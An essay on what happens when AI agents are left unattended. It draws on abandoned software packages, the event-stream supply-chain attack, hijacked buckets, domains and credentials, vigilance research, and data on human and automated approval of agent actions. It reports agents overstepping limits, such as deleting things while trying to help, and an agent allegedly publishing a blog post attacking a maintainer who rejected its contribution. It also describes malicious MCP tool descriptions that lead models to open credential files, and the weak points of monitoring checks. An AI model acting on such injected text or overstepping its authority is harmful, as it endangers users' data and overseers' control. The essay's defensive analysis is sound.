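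The direct way to test whether a package has lost its maintainer is to send them a message and wait, but there is no agreed deadline for a reply. According to Zimmermann, the code-hosting site SourceForge gave an owner 90 days to answer before someone else could take over a project, while CPAN, the archive for the Perl language, informally suggested a year.

### The event-stream takeover

By 2018, the JavaScript package event-stream could be considered either finished or abandoned, and programmers were downloading it about two million times a week. Dominic Tarr wrote it in about 2011 to handle streams of data, and later wrote two replacements he liked better. It became popular only after he had moved on. In Changelog's podcast interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, Tarr said that he had made no feature changes in five years and that his maintenance consisted of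 "basically ignoring it".

Then a stranger emailed to say the package had been useful and offer a few hours of work a week. Nobody had offered to help before, and Tarr gladly handed over control. In *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), he later explained that once the fun has gone, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package", and that sharing publishing rights with contributors had been common practice since npm's early days.

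*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what happened next. The newcomer, who used the name right9ctrl, first made harmless changes, such as upgrading dependencies, adding examples and updating the documentation. On 9 September 2018, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream. A new version of flatmap-stream, released on 5 October, contained hidden malicious code. Many projects accepted minor updates automatically, so they received the code without anyone deciding to install it.

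The code did nothing on most machines. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), it targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and tried to steal the keys to accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. The first clue came on 29 October, when a developer reported an unexpected warning about an outdated function. Another user, Ayrton Sparling, raised the alarm on 20 November, and npm removed the malicious versions six days later.

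Snyk's *malicious code found in npm package event stream* gives the time before discovery as 2.5 months, which fits a count from 9 September. If the count starts on 5 October, the malicious code had been available for about six and a half weeks. Tarr's claim on the podcast that the attack had failed completely seems to be wrong. Copay confirmed to npm that several released versions of its wallet contained the code, and Arvanitis and colleagues conclude that the attack directly affected several users.

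Tarr could not withdraw the bad version because he no longer had access to event-stream. After the handover, he had given up about 340 old packages for the sake of his mental health. He moved many of them to an account whose password he deliberately forgot, and removed himself from those that already had another publisher, including event-stream. He told Changelog that if he had kept his access, he would have withdrawn the version as soon as somebody reported it.

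Event-stream's activity suggested that the package was recovering. It had a new maintainer, fresh documentation and its first releases in a long time. But the new maintainer was an attacker who had gained control by politely offering to help. Attackers can also seize a package without asking anyone, for example by buying the expired domain behind a maintainer's email address.

### What carries over to agents

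Unattended agents can decay much as packages do. When a supplier renames its products or a website changes its login page, an agent that nobody has updated begins to fail. The people who rely on the agent's work are like the projects that depend on an abandoned package, and the npm figures suggest that many of them will react late or not at all. In the clinic example, the stock lasts 6 days, while the npm developers who responded took more than a year on average. Clinic staff would notice an empty shelf sooner than a programmer notices an inactive repository, but relying on them to discover the operator's absence is a weak plan.

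A notice should help here too, when the operator is going on leave or the owner is retiring the agent. The four Abandabot factors can help an organisation decide which agents need a deputy most urgently. The clinics' ordering agent would rank high because its work is essential and suppliers often change their catalogues. The clinics could lower the risk by keeping a way to order by phone. An agent that summarises newsletters would rank near the bottom.

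Unlike an abandoned package, which is harmless without users because it does nothing until another program calls it, an agent with a schedule, credentials and money keeps buying, sending and deleting whether or not anybody wants the results. A developer can also remove a package from a project without asking its maintainer, whereas a supplier who receives odd orders from the clinics' agent can refuse them but cannot switch the agent off.

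*Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software* (Miller, 2026) describes an incident that an abandoned package could not have caused. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires that a human understand each contribution. The agent then allegedly published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of discrimination. How far the agent acted on its own is disputed, and its alleged operator later called the episode a "social experiment".

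Agents may also change how often maintainers leave. Miller expects them to make it easier to replace an abandoned package, but also fears that a flood of poor AI-written contributions will drive more volunteers away. The widely used networking tool curl had a programme that rewarded people for reporting security flaws. By late 2025, fewer than 5% of the reports it received were legitimate, and curl's maintainer shut the programme down. The npm study covers departures up to 2020 and responses up to 2023, so today's figures could be quite different.

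Inactivity is also a much less reliable sign of abandonment with agents, since an orphaned agent may still run every night. A coding agent left in charge of a package could make the package look well maintained. It is more useful to record when somebody last changed the agent's instructions, read its output or answered one of its requests. If the clinics' operator went on leave without a deputy, that record would have no new entries from the first day, even though orders kept going out.

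## What happens to forgotten servers, addresses and credentials

An abandoned package usually stays in its registry under its author's name. But when the holder of a web address, online storage or an account deletes it or stops paying for it, the provider may let somebody else take the name. Programs that use the name get no notice, so they keep sending requests to it and accept whatever comes back unless they check who is answering.

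*Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues, 2019) lists an early case. The developer of go-bindata, a popular package that nobody was maintaining, deleted their GitHub account, and a stranger created a new account under the same name. This gave the stranger control of an address that other people's software already relied on. Somebody noticed the same day, and the stranger's purpose is unknown.

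Credentials cause a related problem, since a key can go on working long after the person who created it has left.

### The abandoned storage buckets

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. Only one customer can hold a bucket name at a time, but after that customer deletes the bucket, another may be able to register the name. In November 2024 the security company watchTowr began looking for deleted buckets that software or documents still pointed to. It focused on names that seemed to have belonged to governments, large companies, security firms and major open-source projects.

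watchTowr registered about 150 of these buckets and logged every request for a file. According to its 2025 report, *8 Million Requests Later*, this cost a little over $400, and the buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. The requests came from government networks in the United States, Britain, Australia, South Korea and elsewhere, and from military networks, banks, universities, a major payment card network and several security companies.

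The danger depended on the type of file and what the requesting program would have checked. Some requests came from Linux machines looking for updates to an antivirus product. Their update tools verify a digital signature, which shows that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key, so they would have rejected a substitute. Many Mac applications also checked that an update came from the original developer, but they did not check the accompanying release notes, which a stranger could have used to persuade people to download something by hand.

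Other requests had little or no such protection. More than a million were for files that list the components a build server needs to assemble a program. Some machines requested complete virtual computers, and others requested unsigned programs. One bucket received requests for settings from what appeared to be newly started VPN appliances, which let remote staff into a company's network. These appliances are probably the closest parallel to an unattended agent, because they start automatically and take instructions from an address that nobody has checked recently.

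WatchTowr sent back nothing harmful, so its logs record which files programs requested but not what those programs would have done with a malicious reply. Some requests may have been routine link checks. WatchTowr presents one as an attempt to build a virtual machine, but the program identified itself as a "box verifier", which suggests it was only testing whether the file existed. A request from a university's network may have come from a visitor's laptop. The company sells a service that finds this kind of weakness, and it picked buckets that looked interesting, so the results are weak evidence about deleted buckets in general.

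The study is more persuasive about how long old references last. One project removed a bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but requests for the project's installer were still reaching the bucket more than nine years later. The website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still carried a 2012 security notice that linked to a software patch in another bucket. CISA removed the link after watchTowr reported it.

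WatchTowr could not safely release the buckets after publicly naming some of them. It returned a few to vendors it already knew and transferred the rest to Amazon, which blocked anyone from creating them again. Finding the original owners would have been difficult because it could have meant identifying the right person in a 20,000-person organisation.

SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms* reports that Amazon attributed the problem to customers deleting buckets that other applications still referred to. Amazon recommended unusual bucket names that nobody would reuse by accident, and a feature from 2020 that lets a program require that a bucket belong to the expected account. This is good advice, but a customer who deletes a bucket cannot see every program and document that mentions it, so the people who run those programs need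 to check ownership too.

### How often strangers take over released names

Organisations also forget about web addresses. Their records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, direct visitors to the right machine or service. A record that points to something the organisation has given up is called a dangling record. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) advises owners to delete such records as soon as they release the resource, but notes that they often forget and that the records can then persist indefinitely.

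Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, looked for actual abuse of these records. They began monitoring about 1.5 million web addresses that pointed to cloud services in January 2020, and were monitoring 3.1 million three years later. They regularly saved each site's front page and list of pages, and looked for suspicious changes that appeared on unrelated sites at about the same time. They found 20,904 hijacks, which affected 31% of Fortune 500 companies.

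The researchers found fewer than one hijack for every hundred addresses monitored, though most of those addresses were presumably still in proper use. About 75% of the page samples contained spam meant to raise other sites' search rankings, much of it for gambling. The researchers also found malware and stolen login cookies, but less often. Many hijacks lasted no more than 15 days, while over a third lasted more than 65. The detection method relied on attackers using similar material on several sites, so it could have missed someone who carefully copied one organisation's original page.

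All the hijacks involved services that let customers choose a resource's name. Frieß and colleagues found none that involved a numerical internet address, which cloud companies hand out from a large pool, and none at Google's cloud service, which assigned names at random. Assigning random names is therefore a simple defence, but it does not help if an organisation lets its whole domain expire.

An expired domain can also expose accounts that its former owner still uses. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examined the email addresses of people who maintained JavaScript packages, using data on 1.63 million packages from June 2021. The addresses were at about 93,000 domains, and an automated search suggested that 5,346 of these were for sale. The researchers checked 50 of the 5,346 individually and found that 33 were not for sale, so they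 checked the whole list by hand.

In 2021, Zahan and colleagues found 2,818 expired domains that were available to buy and still tied to the email addresses of npm maintainers. These maintainers were responsible for 8,494 packages, about 0.5% of the total, which averaged 53,000 downloads over the previous year. Anyone who bought one of the domains could have received a maintainer's password-reset emails and taken over the account, unless it used a different email address or required a second login step. A forgotten renewal fee can therefore put other people's software at risk. Zahan and colleagues reported the problem to npm, so the figures may no longer hold.

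A more recent study suggests that much depends on how often a system checks who holds a domain. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, examined three systems. Maven Central links domains to publishers of Java packages, the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) links them to cryptocurrency wallets by either of two methods, and website certificates link them to the keys with which sites prove their identity to browsers. The researchers counted links that were still valid after their creators had lost the domain.

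| System | When it checks control of the domain | Outdated links | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Once | 15% | No limit; median age so far 3.5 years |
| ENS, older method | Once | 24% | Until a new holder replaces them; median age so far 1.9 years |
| Certificates for new domains | When issuing a certificate, which later expires | 2.7% | Median 75 days |
| ENS, newer method | At every use | None | Usually minutes at most |

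The percentages are not directly comparable, because the certificate data covered only new domains over about six months, while Maven Central has been accumulating links for 20 years. But the last column follows from how the systems are designed. A system that checks only once is unlikely to detect a later change, whereas an expiry date limits the damage even if everyone has forgotten the link.

For Maven Central and the older ENS method, most of the domains disappeared around an anniversary of their registration, which suggests that people did not renew them. On Maven Central, 214 publisher names released new package versions after someone re-registered the lapsed domain. Attackers may have released some of these, but the original publishers may also have kept publishing without the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues say that telling the two apart would require comparing the packages'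 contents and signing keys.

### Machines that keep running

The same study offers indirect evidence about forgotten servers. The researchers followed 675,000 certificates whose domains had lapsed, and contacted the last known server for each one every day. About a third of the certificates were still in use 60 days or more after the domain had lapsed, on servers still running with their old settings.

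This is not a count of idle servers, because a hosting company's machine may hold thousands of customers' certificates and be carefully maintained, with only one customer's settings out of date. Still, a lapsed address evidently does not stop a server, and it would not stop an agent running on that server either.

WatchTowr found something similar with Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021. One of Houseparty's old buckets received requests for the app or its updates from almost 3,000 internet addresses. Some of the requests came from the app's own update program, so copies were apparently still running on people's computers more than three years after the closure. The number of computers is uncertain, because several can share one internet address and one computer can change addresses often.

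### Why credentials outlive the people who held them

When an employee leaves, an administrator normally disables their account, but other credentials the employee created or used may remain valid. These can include keys, which are long strings of characters that programs often use to identify themselves without anyone signing in, and service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs rather than employees.

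To find such credentials, an organisation has to combine records that it usually keeps apart. The *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (2026), a set of test questions for AI security tools, includes a question about Amazon cloud credentials that nobody can trace to a current employee. To answer it, a tool has to compare the credentials with a separate login system and then with the personnel records. If nobody makes that comparison, a former employee's key can still work after the personnel department has recorded their departure.

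Even ordinary staff accounts often stay open too long. *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2023), an audit by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that 75% of the departed workers' accounts it examined at the federal disaster agency remained active after the last workday. The inspector general's figure for Immigration and Customs Enforcement was 84%, or 159 accounts, according to HSToday's *OIG Finds Weaknesses in ICE's IT and Network Access Controls*. These percentages do not show how long the accounts stayed open, and the agencies may have closed some of them within a day or two.

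A third audit used a statistical sample, so it is a better guide to its agency as a whole. It found that 98 of 297 people who had left US Citizenship and Immigration Services, or 33%, still had access to the network, HSToday reported. The largest set of figures, in FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*, covers identity cards that open doors and log people in to computers. Over four years, 137,375 cardholders left the Department of Homeland Security. The department revoked 51% of their cards within the required 18 hours and 22% late. It may never have revoked the other 27%, about 37,000 cards.

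Service accounts, unlike employees, have no departure date to prompt a review. An audit of Customs and Border Protection, described by FedScoop, found that more than 76,000 network users could reach a single service account with extensive powers. When so many people can use one account, it is hard to say who should notice that the account is no longer needed.

An account left open after an employee leaves can give an intruder access to other credentials. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* (2024) describes an attack on a US state government organisation that had not promptly disabled a former administrator's account. An intruder, who had probably found the password in data leaked elsewhere, used the account to enter the internal network. The account gave access to a copy of the former employee's workstation, which the organisation had kept as a virtual machine,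 and to a server the employee had managed. A second administrator's password was stored on that server, and the intruder probably took it from there.

Neither administrator account required a second login step. The organisation learned of the intrusion when documents about its users and computers appeared for sale online. It then disabled the first account, took both machines offline and changed the second administrator's password. Investigators found no sign that the intruder had reached the organisation's sensitive cloud systems. Disabling the former employee's account on time would probably have blocked this route in, but disabling it after the break-in was not enough by itself.

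Keys can remain valid long after they become public. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including cloud computing, payments and AI models. The keys had been visible for an average of 12 months. Many were probably still in use rather than forgotten, but the delay shows how slowly owners deal with exposed keys.

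The researchers emailed the affected organisations. More than half the messages bounced, but about 70% of the sites received at least one. Two weeks later, the number of keys visible on the sites had fallen by half, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. After nearly six months, 56% still worked. Deleting a key from a web page does not disable it, so anyone who copied it earlier can still use it. The damage a key can do varies widely, as some of the GitHub keys opened no code repositories while one opened 3,496.

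### When an agent relies on a name that has changed hands

Many agents use tools built by other people, connecting to them through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Public directories list the programs that provide these tools, known as MCP servers. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 MCP servers from six directories and found 1,379 dead links. Of these, 212 led to GitHub accounts that no longer existed and whose names a stranger could register. They also found 304 accounts that developers had renamed, leaving the old names open to others.

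These counts may overstate the danger, because GitHub blocks reuse of the names of some heavily downloaded repositories. *Context Matters* (2026) reports a stricter test, which checked whether GitHub would let someone recreate the repositories that agent skills depend on. Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Among 238,180 skills, the researchers found 121 that depended on seven vulnerable repositories, and they kept the account names reserved so that nobody else could take them. They tested only repositories with at least five stars, so there were probably others.

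An application that connects a model to an MCP server passes the model a written description of each tool. Li and Gao found that a malicious description could lead the model to take harmful actions, such as opening files that contain credentials, even if the tool's code was harmless. The applications they tested fetched the descriptions again on restart. An operator might therefore approve a description and go on leave, and the agent might later load a stranger's version. If the operator has let tools run without confirmation, the agent can act on the new description without anyone's approval.

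An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of each skill and tool description and having the agent refuse a changed version until somebody reviews it. Directories can help by distributing the files themselves instead of linking to accounts that may change hands.

Copies do not solve the problem when an agent needs current information. Suppose one of the clinics' suppliers closes and lets its domain lapse. A stranger registers the domain and posts a convincing catalogue with new payment details. If the ordering agent checks only the web address, it could send money to the stranger every day. Even with the spending cap, the loss over the operator's two-week holiday could reach $70,000. It would be safer to compare the payment details with a saved record and hold any payment that does not match.

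### When someone else gets the agent's name or key

An agent also has addresses and accounts of its own. The clinics' agent might receive order confirmations and invoices at an email address on the clinics' domain. If the clinics merged with another group, moved to a new domain and let the old one expire, suppliers might keep writing to the old address. A stranger who bought the domain could read those messages, reset the agent's passwords on suppliers' websites and place orders in its name, even if the agent had already been switched off.

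The cheapest protection is to keep the old domain for several years after the agent stops using it. The clinics should pay from a company account and send renewal notices to a shared mailbox. If the notices go to the operator who set up the agent and that person has left, the domain may lapse.

The agent's memory needs similar care. If its plan is in a storage bucket and somebody deletes the bucket while the agent is still running, a stranger could register the same name and supply a different plan. Amazon's ownership check would make the agent reject the replacement, but the agent would then have no plan to follow.

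Keys can pass to other people even when no one gives up a name. *Context Matters* found 12 working credentials inside published skills, including several for paid AI services. A stranger could use such a key at its owner's expense, and if the key belonged to an orphaned agent, the charges might look like the cost of the agent's normal work.

Before an operator leaves, the organisation should list every credential the agent uses and find out whether each will keep working after the operator's login closes. One of the clinics' keys might stop at once and halt the ordering, while another might work for years with nobody responsible for it. An administrator can test this by disabling the operator's login for an hour while the operator is still there and seeing which of the agent's connections fail. Some access may take longer than an hour to expire, so if a connection still works, the administrator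 should also check with the service that issued the credential.

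## How much a human supervisor can be expected to catch

Many of the failures described so far left traces in plain view, such as five oversized machines on a list, a mailbox that still held a secret, or a radio station whose presenter hardly spoke. To stop such a failure, someone has to look, notice that something is wrong and know what to do. People often fail at each of these steps, for reasons psychologists have studied since the 1940s.

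A supervisor who watches for a long time begins to miss things, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A supervisor with other work to do checks a dependable machine less and less, which is called automation complacency. Someone who has left a job to a machine for months may no longer know the job well enough to take over. These problems need different remedies. A half-hour break can restore vigilance, for example, but it won't help an operator who has forgotten how to place an order by hand.

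### Watching for too long

In the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for a study, and Norman Mackworth responded with the first systematic laboratory experiments on vigilance, published in 1948.

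Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the main test. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white dial, one equal step each second. On average, the pointer skipped a step about every two minutes, and participants had to report it. Some watched for an hour or two without stopping, while others had a half-hour break between two half-hour sessions.

The National Academies report that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and then more slowly. Participants who took a break recovered completely. Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, charts detection falling from about 85% to 75% in one experiment, and from around 70% to just over 50% in two others. The starting points matter as much as the decline, since even fresh observers with nothing else to do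 missed between a seventh and a third of the signals.

Urging people to concentrate does not seem to help. In one version of Mackworth's test, a telephone message after an hour encouraged participants to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. But the interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because warning another group to be on high alert at certain times had no effect. Feedback on performance did help. Telling a supervisor to "monitor the agent closely" is therefore unlikely to achieve much on its own.

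Researchers still disagree about why observers catch less over time. Observers might become worse at telling a skipped step from a normal one, grow more reluctant to report a skip they only half noticed, or just stop looking. Reluctance can be rational, because someone who has seen few signals learns to expect few. This fits with evidence that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are common, and that practice with common signals improves their detection of rare ones later. These findings also support planting test errors in an agent's output from time to time.

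The evidence is mixed on whether people would watch an agent's log better than they watched Mackworth's clock. Observers do worse when harmless events arrive quickly and at irregular intervals, as happens in most logs. But in several experiments with complicated displays, detection hardly declined over several hours, although observers still missed a fair number of signals. A log that takes some thought to follow might hold a reader's attention better than the clock's pointer did.

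Few operators watch an agent continuously for two hours, so the vigilance research applies most directly to someone auditing a whole day's transcript. That person should probably read it in half-hour stretches with real breaks, starting with the actions that could do the most harm.

### Trusting what usually works

Most operators check on an agent in between other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested a similar situation. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they also had to notice when the system missed one. In some sessions, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. In others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

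After about 20 minutes, people noticed substantially fewer of the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. But when they had no other task, they noticed failures very efficiently in both cases. Tiredness cannot easily explain this difference. More likely, people gave their attention to their other tasks, steering and fuel, because they had seen no recent reason to worry about the automation.

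People usually use an agent because they have other work to do, and that work can distract them from supervising it. An agent that behaves the same way every day also gives its operator little reason to check it. To counter this, an operator could set aside a fixed time to check the agent and do nothing else during that time.

A well-documented fatal case of complacency occurred during the testing of an automated car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

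The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour. Its system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The investigators ruled out fatigue, drugs and a lack of experience with the system. The phone had distracted her throughout the trip, which is a reason not to connect the 19 minutes with the 20 minutes in the flight simulator. If complacency was the cause, she had presumably become complacent on earlier drives.

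The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it criticised Uber for not recognising the risk of complacency or taking effective steps against it. Uber had designed the system so that it would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made those features available again.

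Uber's choices are the more useful part of the case for someone planning an agent deployment. Uber relied on a test operator who might go many hours without needing to act and then have only a few seconds to prevent a crash. The DN42 operator's plan had a similar weakness because it relied on one person noticing a problem in time.

### Forgetting how to do the work

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they are needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

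According to research, experienced programmers who supervise coding agents come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they lose touch with the code, they find it harder to fix even simple problems. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire the skills they would need to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval of a model's work to train and evaluate the model. A tired reviewer may approve any plan that reads well, and if the company counts this as a success, the model may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve. The next reviewer then has even less information for judging the plan. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't report having observed it.

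The paper's evidence for skill loss is suggestive but not conclusive. It comes from several fields, and none of it comes from following a group of agent operators over time. One cited study found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which doesn't establish that a clinic manager will forget how to order gloves. It is hardly controversial that people get worse at things they stop doing, but how quickly this happens is uncertain, and nobody seems to have measured it for people who supervise agents.

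There is better evidence that knowledge helps when an agent gets into difficulty. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, using a model to read each transcript and rate how well the user understood the task. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in a verified success, such as code that passed its tests. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

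Anthropic compared different people, so the figures do not show anyone's skills fading. The model may also have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well. Still, much of the benefit came from a moderate level of knowledge. Intermediate users and experts both had at least partial success about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for novices. This suggests that a deputy needs a working grasp of the job but not mastery of it.

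As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly practise the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work. In the clinic example, the operator and the deputy could take turns placing the day's 8 orders by hand once a month. This would take perhaps an hour or two, and since the clinics hold 6 days of stock, a few mistakes would do little harm.

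### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they do something risky and cannot go on until a person responds. Such an approval prompt does not rule out complacency, because people can respond without thinking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, the second model that normally screens actions in its cloud runs.

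The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked it 89% of the time. The totals that Anthropic gives are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this fall may reflect who the testers were. If people who click quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that saw the dangerous command late. The automated check's results did not change with session length.

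Suppose an agent requests 20 commands like these over several weeks. One reviewer would stop about 3 and let 17 through. If a second reviewer also had to approve each command, and the two made their mistakes independently, about 75% of the commands would get past both (0.864 × 0.864), so together they would catch about 5 of the 20. It would take about 15 such reviewers to match the automated check.

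Two reviewers would probably catch less than 25% of dangerous commands, because they are unlikely to be independent. They read the same text after the same long run of harmless requests. If both had already answered more than 50 prompts, they would catch only about 10% between them. Each may also take less care because of the other. And some dangerous commands look more innocent than others, so a command that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the other.

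The experiment's results hint that human testers and the automated check tend to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Two people with similar training probably share more blind spots than a person and a program do.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results while announcing that it would make the automated check the default for many customers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and may have known less about what it would affect. An engineer protecting a company's customer database would probably do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would make most people more careful, and the commands were clearly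 dangerous. I would not use 13.6% as a precise estimate for any other workplace, but the true rate would have to be much higher for routine approval to be a strong safeguard.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not necessarily mean they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which is more informative. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, take longer to read and concern what the user wants. The gap suggests that people look harder at a few substantial decisions than at a long series of small ones, although users may also reject plans for reasons of taste.

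Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission prompts turned off, and nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. An organisation that counts approval prompts among its safeguards should therefore check whether its staff still see them. It should also expect operators to click just as reflexively through periodic requests to confirm that they are present.

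### What experienced users do instead

One objection is that people may learn to supervise agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine judge what it returns, whereas people supervising an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions with its agents offers some support for the objection. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

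Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a rising rate of automatic approval may mean that people have switched to a better and less tedious way of supervising, not that they have stopped.

Users' reasons for interrupting make this a little less reassuring. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, The Decoder reports. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user had enough help already or wanted to do the next step personally. The study had no planted errors, so it cannot show what share of real problems the experienced users caught. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

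More importantly, an operator has to be present to interrupt an agent. A skilled operator who watches casually and steps in at the right moment may supervise very well while at work but not at all during two weeks' leave. The shift away from advance approval removes a check that would have made an unattended agent wait. Organisations should therefore review an agent's permissions before its operator goes away, even if the operator has managed it well for months.

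### Letting a program do the watching

During a long series of routine approvals, an automated check that catches 89% of dangerous commands and is unaffected by boredom largely removes the need for human attention. In the 1,053-tester experiment, requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Other tests also favour the automated check. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the check with malicious actions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of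 these actions that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

The check works less well when an agent goes too far while trying to be helpful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 such actions, which included deleting something the agent thought was in the way. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. The cases are still valuable because they came from actual work.

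The check's design helps explain its misses. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for approval. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

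This weakness could get worse during a long absence. While operators are present, they keep sending messages that clarify what they want. After they leave, the check has only old messages to use, and a broad instruction written in March may have to cover whatever the agent tries to do in June. Nobody appears to have tested how the check performs under these conditions. Operators can reduce the risk by writing down what the agent must not do before they leave.

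Checking individual actions also doesn't show whether the work as a whole makes sense, so somebody still has to look at the results. Each of the Grok radio station's weather messages was harmless, and only the repetition was a problem. The clinics' agent could order the wrong size of gloves every morning, and a check designed to block destructive or unauthorised actions would allow each order if it was within the agent's spending cap and from an approved supplier.

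When the check blocks an action, the user usually doesn't need to be told, because the agent is notified and looks for a safer way to continue. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without an interface for asking the user, it shuts the process down.

False alarms alone could bring a long session to this point. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions in a single session, or about ten days at 500 actions a day. A newer version of the check may make fewer mistakes, and an agent that starts a new session each morning would start a new count. Still, an operator who leaves one session running for a month should expect it to need a person at some point.

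Agents also stop on their own. On complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder. In 35% of these pauses it offers a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asks for missing credentials or access. Anthropic considers such pauses an important safety mechanism, which seems fair when someone is there to answer, but if the operator is on a flight, the question goes unanswered in the meantime.

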